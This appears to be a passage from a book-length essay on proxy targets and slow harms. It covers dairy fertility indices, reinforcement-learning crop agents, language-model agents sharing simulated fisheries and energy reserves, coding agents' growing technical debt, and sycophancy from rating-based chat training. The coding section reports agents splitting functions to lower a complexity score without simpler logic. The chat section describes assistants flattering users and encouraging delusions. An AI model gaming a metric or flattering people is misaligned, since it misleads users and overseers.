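By then the fertility rating itself had become inaccurate. Farmers wait for a while after calving before they inseminate a cow, and the rating assumed that they all waited 50 days. USDA's original formula shows why this matters:

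pregnancy rate = 21 ÷ (days open − waiting period + 11)

A cow that conceives on day 101 after calving has a pregnancy rate of 34% if the farmer began inseminating on day 50, but 66% if the farmer waited until day 80. As farmers changed their practices, the rating partly measured their choices instead of the cows' genes, which is close to a causal Goodhart failure.

CDCB began to investigate in 2024 because more than 55% of bulls' ratings had fallen at every update for a year, when roughly equal numbers should rise and fall, and because genetic fertility seemed to be declining even though farmers were selecting hard for it. CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) describes the two-year review that followed. The new method uses each herd's own waiting period, and CDCB added a rating that doesn't depend on the waiting period. CDCB tested the changes on seven successive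 updates, and Interbull, an international body that checks national ratings, validated them.

The new ratings, introduced in August 2026, show genetic fertility rising, whereas the old ones showed it flat or falling. The average young Holstein bull's rating rose from 0.60 points below the breed's baseline to 0.67 above it, according to CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026). The cows had not changed, so breeders had been using a misleading measure of fertility to choose bulls for some years.

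### Why this target was easier to correct

About 10,000 American herds send in records on nearly four million cows a year. Milk recorders had noted calving dates for decades, so when USDA later decided to examine fertility, it could work out trends back to 1960. The rice researchers at Los Baños could not work out past trends in their soil because they had kept no early samples.

The farmers who choose the bulls also pay for poor fertility. By USDA's figures, each insemination costs about $43, including semen, labour, hormones and a pregnancy check. Nobody had to compensate farmers for choosing bulls with more fertile daughters, whereas Punjab would have had to compensate farmers for giving up rice. But farmers still needed national ratings, because no single farm has enough of a bull's daughters to tell whether they conceive easily. Those ratings came 17 years after Freeman's warning.

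The damage was also reversible. Ma and colleagues found that 40 years of selection had changed the frequency of gene variants across about 40% of the genome but had not eliminated any of the variants. So breeders could still select in the other direction.

### What the index leaves out

Net merit measures profit, and USDA states that the index gives animal welfare no monetary value. A case of mastitis, a painful udder infection, counts for $98, which covers treatment, lost milk and similar costs but not the cow's pain. Breeding for profit can still reduce suffering where illness is expensive. In August 2026 CDCB introduced ratings for calves' resistance to respiratory disease and diarrhoea, and its *August 2026 Evaluations* cites the cost of raising calves as a reason. But a harm that costs the farmer little gets little weight, however bad it is for the animal.

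The index also counts only the profit from a bull's daughters, not from his granddaughters and their descendants, although VanRaden thought that including these later generations might hardly change the rankings.

Inbreeding is a more serious omission. A farmer gains by using the highest-ranked bull, but if everyone uses the same few bulls, the whole breed loses genetic diversity. Breeders now use DNA tests to choose bulls before the bulls have any daughters, which speeds up progress but can also speed up this loss. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports that pedigree inbreeding in French Holsteins rose by 0.09 percentage points a year between 2005 and 2010, and by 0.49 a year between 2012 and 2015, after breeders adopted such tests. That is a short period, and the increase was much smaller in another French breed, the Montbéliarde. The Norwegian Red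 has an effective population of about 240, which implies that inbreeding rises by only about 0.2 percentage points per generation (1 ÷ 480).

USDA recommends using computer programs to avoid mating close relatives. This protects individual calves from inbreeding, but it doesn't stop the breed as a whole from becoming more closely related.

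## AI agents managing simulated farms and shared resources

A farmer can overrule a breeding index that seems to favour the wrong bulls, but an AI agent trained to run a farm is guided only by its score, so it will protect the soil or a river only if doing so raises that score. Such agents have been trained almost entirely on simulated fields, which let researchers change one part of the score and see how this affects the fertilizer, the water and the crop.

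### How an agent learns to farm

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize the reward assigned by a rule called the reward function. Training can take thousands or millions of attempts, but a field allows only one or two a year. Researchers therefore use a crop simulator, a program that calculates each day's growth from the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions.

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trained agents to grow maize in a simulator called DSSAT. On each simulated day the agent received 28 kinds of information, including rainfall, leaf area and the amount of nitrate leaching from the soil. It then chose one of five doses of nitrogen, from none to 160 kilos per hectare, and one of five amounts of water, from none to 24 litres per square metre. Over a season, its reward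 added up to

w₁ × yield − w₂ × nitrogen applied − w₃ × water applied − w₄ × nitrogen leached

If the first three weights are market prices and the fourth is zero, this is the farmer's profit after paying for fertilizer and water. The researchers trained agents under five sets of weights and compared them with a published guideline for farmers. In Florida, the results per hectare were:

| Policy | Nitrogen applied (kg) | Water (litres per m²) | Nitrogen leached (kg) | Yield (kg) |
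|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Profit, water free | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 |
| Profit, fertilizer free | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Profit, fertilizer at double price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Leaching penalized | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |

### What input prices do

With free fertilizer, the agent must have spread nitrogen on at least 125 days, since it could apply no more than 160 kilos at a time. At the normal price, the nitrogen would have cost about $15,700, for a crop worth $1,700. The agent produced only 13 kilos more maize than the policy trained for profit, which used 200 kilos of nitrogen. Once the crop had enough nitrogen, adding more didn't change the score, so the exact amount was more or less arbitrary. The researchers evaluated only one trained policy for each reward, and a policy from another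 training run might have used far less.

Free water gave the agent a reason to use more. It applied an extra 612 litres per square metre, which would normally have cost $673, to grow an extra $62 worth of maize. Free electricity gives Punjab's farmers much the same incentive.

When the agent had to pay for both inputs, leaching fell to a sixth of the guideline's level, although the reward did not penalize leaching. When nitrogen washes out of the soil, the farmer loses fertilizer and some water that he has paid for. Ordinary prices can therefore prevent a harm that the reward leaves out, as long as the harm comes from waste. They do little about the harm that remains. Doubling the price of fertilizer reduced leaching by only one more kilo and reduced the maize yield by nearly 500 kilos. Adding a penalty for leaching didn't reduce it further.

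The comparison with the guideline somewhat favors the agent. The agent trained on weather from 1982, the same year used to test it, and had daily measurements of nitrate leaching, while a guideline has to work in any year without such measurements. Training also discounted future rewards by 1% a day, so a dollar earned 125 days later counted as about 28 cents. This probably made the agent use less fertilizer early in the season than a farmer would.

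Charging agents for inputs doesn't always reduce their use. *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym* (Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues, 2022) reports that many profit-maximizing agents applied substantially more nitrogen than expert schedules for Pennsylvania. The researchers suggest that the experts had allowed for environmental rules that the agents weren't given. An agent charged for fertilizer will use less where farmers are wasting it, but more where farmers have been limiting it to protect the water.

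### Training on one year at a time

Tao's agents farmed for a single season, so nothing they did to the soil could affect a later harvest. Turchetta and colleagues used a simulator that carries the soil's carbon and nitrogen over from one year to the next. Each week, the agent decided how much nitrogen to apply, and its reward was the value of the crop minus the cost of the nitrogen. They trained some agents on one-year episodes and others on episodes of two or five years. The table gives profits in thousands of dollars per hectare a year:

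| Policy | Over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the period tested | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Trained on one year | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Expert schedule for Pennsylvania | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| No fertilizer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Assuming its first-year earnings were the same in every test, the agent trained on one year earned about $2,050 in the first year, $1,810 in the second and $1,610 per year after that. A one-year test would not have shown this decline.

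The results without fertilizer suggest that the simulated soil began with a store of nitrogen. An agent trained on one year would then have had reason to use up that store and none to replace it, much like policy A in the earlier example of two ways to farm one field. But it had also never farmed depleted soil, so it may not have learned to add more fertilizer there. Turchetta and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One way to do so would be to train one-year agents on soils with different amounts of nitrogen. If their profits still fell over five years, the short horizon would be the likely cause.

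In another experiment, the agents applied no fertilizer and chose each spring between maize and soybeans. Soybeans add nitrogen to the soil. Agents trained over 19 years learned to plant mostly soybeans with an occasional crop of maize, and earned slightly more than a farmer who always grew soybeans. They maintained the soil's nitrogen although their reward counted only profit. A long horizon was enough because depleting the nitrogen would have reduced the farm's own later profits, but it would not have been enough to protect a river downstream. At a second site, over 36 years, the agents earned an average of $1,130 a year, compared with $1,190 for a fixed rotation of two soybean crops and one of maize.

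### What newer systems count

*WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) is a simulator with 23 annual crops and two perennials, pears and jujubes. It can run for several years but can't yet rotate crops. Its default reward is yield, and users can add penalties for inputs or for fertilizer running off the field. In one test with potatoes, the researchers imposed a very large penalty each time runoff occurred. The agent still caused some, even when it could observe the rainfall and the fertilizer on the soil. So penalizing a harm does not guarantee that an agent will learn to avoid it.

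Most other recent work scores yield or money. *To Measure or Not* (2025) rewards wheat yield and limits the nitrogen an agent may apply to 200 kilos per hectare. The agent must also pay to measure the soil and the crop, and it learns not to measure them if measuring costs enough. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) scores profit, and *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) scores only the yield lost by not choosing the best treatment. Both replay records of real field trials instead of using a simulator. Yang's *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) includes a penalty for leaching but tests the agent only in simulation. None of these scores includes the condition of the soil after the harvest.

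### What a simulator leaves out

An agent can't learn about an effect that its simulator doesn't contain. In a real field, 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare would almost certainly kill the maize. In Tao's simulation, that dose didn't reduce the yield, so the agent couldn't discover that it was dangerous. In the Pennsylvania experiment, agents usually planted soybeans around the beginning of April, because a longer season produced a larger crop. Early planting risks frost, but frost never killed a crop in the simulations. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that the simulator made soybeans too hardy.

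A better reward or a longer horizon doesn't fix an omission of this kind. Suppose someone in 1970 had trained an agent to grow Indonesian rice in a simulator where insecticide killed planthoppers, but which left out the spiders that eat them. The agent would have learned to spray, however many years it practised and however heavily the reward penalized lost rice. The simulator's builders would have had to know about the spiders to include them, and few people did at the time. Simulators are therefore more useful for studying harms that scientists already understand, such as leaching, than for finding new ones.

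Researchers can make an agent more robust by varying the weather and soil in the simulator during training. This prepares the agent for errors in the simulator's numerical values, but not for the effects of a process the simulator leaves out.

### A trial in English wheat fields

According to Solow and colleagues, real-world use of reinforcement learning for growing crops has been limited to controlled settings such as greenhouses. The closest recent field trial used other kinds of AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on yields from Broadbalk, the wheat experiment at Rothamsted, to recommend a total nitrogen dose for each season (*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, 2026). In 2024–25 they compared its advice with standard practice at five sites. Yields did not differ significantly at any site, though at one of them the model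 recommended 197 kilos of nitrogen per hectare instead of 320.

But the grain contained less protein at all five sites, and significantly less at four. Millers typically want 13% protein, so a farmer who followed the advice could have harvested the same weight of wheat and been paid less for it. The following season, a language model adjusted the timing of the doses to suit the weather, the machinery and the need for protein, and an agronomist checked each change. At the two sites tested, farmers used 24% and 12.5% less nitrogen without a significant loss of yield or protein. The agronomist had to reject one proposal because it applied the rules for animal feed to wheat meant for flour.

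Each treatment had only four plots at these two sites, so a modest yield loss could have gone unnoticed. The environmental benefit is also unproven. The researchers measured nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilized soil emits, at three sites in the first season and found no significant difference.

Researchers can also learn little about the soil from one season. Wheat without any fertilizer yielded 4.0 and 5.2 tonnes per hectare at the two sites, compared with about one tonne on Broadbalk's long-unfertilized plot, so the soil at both sites evidently supplies a lot of nitrogen. Researchers would have to keep the same plots going for years to find out whether the lower doses would still be enough after that supply had shrunk.

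### Language models sharing a fishery

A crop agent doesn't share its field the way Punjab's farmers share an aquifer. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to see how language models manage a shared resource. Five agents, all running the same model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If less than 5 tonnes are left, the fishery collapses.

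The five agents can take 10 tonnes each per month, 50 in total, indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month's catch and grow back to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 remain and grow back to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. They have caught 160 tonnes, when they could have caught 600 in a year.

The researchers ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two equivalent settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in eight of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Eight other models in the main comparison never did, and most failed in the first month. Agents that could communicate overused the resource 21% less than those that could not.

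In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 preserved the fish for 12 months in every run, while the smaller models failed within two months. GPT-4o was too cautious and caught only 59% of what it could have taken safely.

Many of the failures seem to have come from poor foresight rather than greed. Both teams tried adding a sentence telling agents that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini survived twelve months with this sentence, compared with one month without it. The sentence was meant to make agents consider what would happen if everyone did the same, but it also gave them the limit they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the number alone may explain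 the improvement.

The description of the task also affected the results. Curvo and colleagues changed the fishery to a shared house where rubbish piles up, but kept the mathematics the same. Most of the small models that had emptied the lake then lasted the full 12 months. A model's success in the fishery is therefore weak evidence of how it would manage a real resource.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the task more realistic by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. A run ended as soon as one agent starved, so agents could fail by taking too little as well as too much. When the resource grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. When it grew back slowly, most groups failed much sooner.

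### An energy reserve without discussion

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four agents, all copies of one model, a shared reserve of electricity. Each agent had to keep its own power supply going throughout the run. The researchers warned the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but did not ask them to preserve it. The agents could not communicate and did not know that each run lasted 24 rounds.

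The reserve started half full, at 30 kilowatt-hours, where it renews itself fastest. The four agents together needed 11 a round from it. The researchers varied how fast the reserve could renew itself and measured how far it fell, on average, below the half-full mark:

| Fastest renewal (kWh a round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
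| 10.00 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy only when it could renew as much as they needed. In the scarcest condition they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. At least 93% of the backup power they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run.

The shortfall was 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round so, ignoring wear on the store, the agents could have held the reserve steady if each had cut its night-time use of 10 kilowatt-hours by about 5%. Without these cuts, the reserve would fall to 20 in five rounds and to zero in ten, because it renews more slowly as it empties.

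Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users who planned ahead would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before. If they valued each round 10% less, they would drain it about as far as the language models did. The models therefore look impatient, but they may instead have misunderstood how the reserve renews itself, and the results fit either explanation. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall fell from 46% to 10%.

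### Letting agents make rules

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the fishery again to test eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though not the strongest available by the end of 2026. Each of the five agents now needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the group. In some runs, the agents could also write laws, such as a catch limit, as short computer programs and vote on them.

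When fish were plentiful, no one starved during the 12 rounds in 21 of 40 runs without laws and in 30 of 40 runs where agents could make laws. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rehm then shrank the lake until it could supply only 28 units a round to agents who needed 35. Without laws, no group kept all its members, and with laws, one did. Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but almost always voted it down. In a separate test, the same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when voters could see who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later.

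A common fund of 100 units raised the number of intact groups to 11 of 40, and ten of those groups still had all five members. But at a shortfall of seven units a round, the fund would last about 14 rounds, so Rehm's 12-round runs would have ended before it ran out.

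## AI coding agents and chat assistants rewarded for the task at hand

Rehm's simulated fisheries stopped after 12 rounds, but real software and real people are still there after an AI system finishes a task. A coding agent mostly works until its program passes the tests, and developers train chat assistants largely on whether people like a reply when they read it. An agent can therefore pass the tests with code that is hard to change, and an assistant can give a reply that the user likes but that leaves them worse off.

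### Code that gets messier as agents extend it

Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work a quick solution creates later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how it builds up in code written by agents running 15 AI models. The agents work through 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but it has no memory of writing that code and never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. It must later make the program handle other programming languages, match code by its structure and fix what it finds. If the agent wrote the first version only for Python, it has to rewrite much of that version.

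The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that repeat other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. Each function gets a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions that each have 4 paths and 25 lines and weigh 20. Its erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%.

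Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines and 13 paths to 240 lines and 92 paths. The function handled seven options with nearly identical blocks of code, where one shared block would have been enough.

The agents also did worse on the tests as they went on. The share of checkpoints at which a program passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. The later specifications may have been harder, so these results don't show that messy code caused the failures.

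For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 34% in those projects and 68% in the agents' code. It had risen in 53% of the human projects for which they could calculate a trend. They also report that erosion rose five times as fast in the agents' code, but that figure is less reliable because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, whereas the human figure comes from up to 30 saved changes picked at random from a project's history.

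Telling agents to avoid messy code helped at the start. With such a prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%. But for most models the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the prompt, and only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompt also reduced the share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Does messy code make the next task harder?

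Erosion is itself a proxy, and it matters only if it makes a program harder to use or change. SlopCodeBench offers only weak evidence that it does. Erosion had almost no correlation with how many tests the agent passed at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a small correlation with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, consists of 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. The agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the project developers' code at that point and once from its own earlier work. The task and the tests are the same both times, so any consistent difference comes from the inherited code. They tested five coding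 systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of results.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap was larger when the researchers also required every earlier test to pass:

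| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | All tests passed, from developers' code | All tests passed, from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% is partly a result of how it is defined, because the agent would have had to repair an old fault that nobody had told it about. But in those cases it also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. In one project, an agent wrote a function for reading text that split the text in a way that lost the line endings. On the next task, it found its faulty method in the code and copied it. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' version.

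The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. After Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that the agent had already completed by accident or that they could not check, the agent's own code scored 2.7 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that any disadvantage in passing all the tests together is at most half a point. For the new task alone, their results are still consistent with a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points.

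The two studies can both be right, because SlopCodeBench mainly measures how messy the code becomes, while SWE-Maintain measures how much the agent's earlier work hinders the next task. An agent can work with badly organized code that is correct, at least for a while. The SlopCodeBench agents also did far more work, building whole programs from scratch over three to eight checkpoints, whereas the developers' typical change in SWE-Maintain altered 17 lines of a project that people had already organized. Messy code that hardly affects two small changes might matter after two hundred, or it might never matter much if agents keep getting better at reading bad code.

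One case in SWE-Maintain shows how tests could miss a problem that appears later. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers had defined a missing term once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places its task used. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code relied on the missing definition, and 8 of 10 tests then failed. In a real project, whoever wrote that later code might have noticed the problem.

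Agents in SWE-Maintain could not see the tests for earlier tasks. Many real projects keep such tests with the code, so an agent can run them and fix a fault immediately. The measured gap may therefore be larger than it would be in a well-tested project, and smaller than in one without tests for the behaviour that breaks.

### Reporting complexity to newer agents

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested whether regular measurements would help four newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Whenever an agent changed its code, it received a list of the changed functions with more than six paths and a request to simplify them. Other agents received the same instructions equally often but without the measurements.

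On 35 SlopCodeBench problems, agents that got only instructions ended with erosion between 5% and 70%, depending on the model. When agents also got measurements, erosion ended below 1% for all four models. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the repeated instructions accounted for most of the reduction, lowering erosion from about 43% to 5%. Continual feedback can evidently keep erosion from increasing where a prompt at the start of each checkpoint did not.

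Much of this improvement came from splitting functions. An agent can divide a function with 20 paths into four functions with five or six paths each, and erosion falls to zero even though the program makes the same decisions. When the researchers merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. This looks like Goodhart's law, though not entirely, because shorter functions can be easier to read and test, and total branching in those three models' programs also fell by 14 to 21%.

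The simpler code was no more correct. Its average pass rate on the hidden tests was 1.7 percentage points lower, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Chapados and colleagues expect benefits to appear in larger programs that agents extend for longer, but they have not shown this. Giving other agents reports on which lines their own tests had missed made erosion worse for three of the four models.

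### Agents' code in real projects

The clearest evidence of a delayed harm outside the laboratory concerns Cursor, an AI coding tool. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters wrote three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they otherwise would have, but that gain was gone after two months. Automatic warnings about possible faults stayed 30% higher and code complexity 41% higher, and the researchers estimate that both slowed later work. Most of these projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the tools have improved greatly since. For more autonomous agents, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, which also persisted.

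*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports more reassuring results for individual contributions. It tracked accepted changes from five agents and from people for 90 days. Developers undid 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an autonomous agent. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Users choose which tasks to give each agent, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

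Kraishan also found that none of the agents' code needed more follow-up work per line than human code. But he divided the number of later changes by the size of the original contribution, so the same number of changes gives a larger contribution a better score. One later change counts as 2 per 100 lines for a 50-line contribution but 0.2 for a 500-line one. The median contribution was 52 lines for people and 495 for Claude Code, which had the best score.

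In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code for up to a year. Developers replaced agents' lines about as often as human-written ones, but at any given time they were about 1.5 times as likely to change an agent's line to fix a fault. The second result may not be solid, because Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated the analysis on other projects in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) and found that it depended on how they classified the reason for each change.

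The study also compared how long lines of code written by agents and by humans lasted, using 88 variations of the analysis. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. This is only weak evidence of quality, since developers may leave a line alone either because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

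Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a much longer comparison but have no results yet. They will ask agents to redo repairs that programmers made before 2021, starting each agent from human code, and add up the differences to estimate how each project's quality would have changed over many releases. They acknowledge that this could miss damage that compounds when agents build on their own work.

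None of these studies shows that training agents to pass tests makes their code messy. To find out, researchers would have to train similar agents under different rewards, as Tao and colleagues did with simulated maize. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes two ways training may lengthen code. Models that score replies tend to give longer ones higher scores, and a common reinforcement-learning method has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Researchers had not directly studied how either affects code quality. Erosion also rose in half of the human projects, so some of it probably comes simply from extending software.

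### How immediate ratings train a chat assistant

Developers commonly train chat assistants with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, if the two replies have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

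1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose 60% of people prefer a reply that praises the user's business plan and 40% prefer one that points out a flaw. The reward model will score the praise about 0.4 higher. An assistant trained only to maximize this score would praise the plan every time, even though 40% of people preferred the criticism. Developers usually also penalize the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect. But the score does not depend on whether the business succeeds or fails a year later.

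Rewarding an assistant for the task at hand is sensible when people can judge a reply at once, for example by whether an explanation is clear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it works badly for advice about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where good advisers sometimes say unwelcome things. Companies rarely find out how such advice turned out, and even when they do, it is hard to tell which reply affected the outcome. Ratings, by contrast, are plentiful and immediate, much as yield figures were for plant breeders.

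Training of this kind can produce sycophancy, agreeing with or praising users without good reason. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. Anderson and colleagues see such reversals as a sign that the problem is not rare. They also note that users complained again when the assistant became colder, so complaints alone are a poor guide to how much warmth is good for people. Flattery is also one of the easier faults to catch, since a user can see it in a single conversation but could not notice a gradual loss of skill or friendships that way.

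### Alignment myopia and the evidence for it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that current methods are short-sighted because they treat what users prefer in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them over time. They look at the effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are, and in each area they describe an immediate benefit that would earn good ratings and a later harm that would not affect those ratings. For instance, an assistant that writes a student's essay saves the student effort today, but the student may learn less.

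The evidence for these later harms varies widely. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI at first made the doctors more productive, while their expertise gradually eroded. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict and more dependent on the AI. The study is important because it links flattery to a harm that the user may not notice, although people don't always do what they intend to after an argument.

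The claims about society as a whole have much less behind them:

| Suggested long-term harm | Evidence cited | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of professional skill | Year-long study of cancer specialists | Measured in one profession |
| Human company feels like more effort | Ibrahim and colleagues | Measured over time |
| Less willingness to repair relationships | Cheng and colleagues | Measured as intentions |
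| People add less to shared knowledge | Economics working paper | Conjectured |
| Communities remember less together | Researchers' warnings | Conjectured |
| More volatile public mood | 2015 book on sentiment, technology and politics | Conjectured |

The book in the last row appeared years before people began using chat assistants like today's, so it can at most suggest how such an effect might work.

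Other results are neutral or positive. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that following it does not improve their well-being. This supports the view that users' willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of its value, but it isn't evidence of harm. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Denton and colleagues accept that companions can help people who already have a moderate number of social ties, and that carefully designed AI tutoring can support learning.

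They also cite a longitudinal randomized trial of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that long-term use can contribute to withdrawal and loneliness. Chatbots could plausibly relieve loneliness for some people and deepen it for others. Studies that only compare heavy and light users can't establish either effect, because lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place.

The most alarming cases Anderson and colleagues describe come from journalists, who reported that assistants encouraged users' increasingly delusional ideas over days or weeks of conversation, and that some of these users ended up in hospital or jail. These reports show that an assistant can keep encouraging someone who is becoming seriously ill, but not how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

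Even where researchers have measured a harm, short-sighted training may not be the cause. Doctors who rely on AI for their judgments could lose practice just as quickly with a blunt, accurate program never trained on ratings. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one of several causes. Their argument is more convincing for sycophancy, because ratings can rank the worse reply higher. That makes the target misspecified, not merely incomplete, in the terms used earlier for crop yield. How much lasting harm this has done is still largely unknown.

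Measuring results over a longer period would not be enough to fix the problem. Denton and colleagues point to the systems that recommend videos and posts. Companies first trained these systems to win clicks. Some later switched to longer-term measures, but most of those companies measured whether users kept coming back, which people with a compulsive habit also do. Training on feedback given in hindsight might come closer to what users want, but it would still miss harm to other people.

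Someone also has to decide what counts as being better off. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being, in which users choose whether the assistant should do as they ask, think a problem through with them or challenge them. Users could always overrule its advice. This avoids imposing one idea of a good life on everyone, but the people who most need criticism may be the least likely to turn the mode on.

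Evidence about long-term effects also tends to arrive after developers have finished training a model. Researchers need months to follow users with diaries and repeated surveys, and those users meanwhile change jobs, make friends and try other AI systems. By the time a year-long study ends, the developer may have replaced the model being studied.

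## What would have caught the harms earlier

Researchers may need years to learn whether chat assistants cause slow harm. In farming, enough time has passed that we can roughly date when people first warned of each harm, when they began to measure it, and when someone with the power to act did so.

### The farming cases by date

| Case | Start | First documented warning | First systematic measurement | First binding response | State today |
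|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab's groundwater | Mid-1960s | 1968 | 1973, about 600 wells | 2008, earliest planting date for rice | Pumping at 152% of available water |
| Indonesia's planthoppers | Late 1960s | 1982 or earlier | 1982 or earlier, sprayed and unsprayed plots | 1986, insecticide ban | Controls relaxed after 1999, large outbreaks in 2010–11 |
| Soil at Los Baños | 1963 | – | 1968, fixed nitrogen rates | 1991, researchers changed their methods | Yields fairly level, but only with constant adjustment |
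| Mississippi nitrogen | By the 1960s | About 1971, low oxygen in the Gulf | 1985, yearly survey of the Gulf | None for most fields | Low-oxygen zone averages twice the goal |
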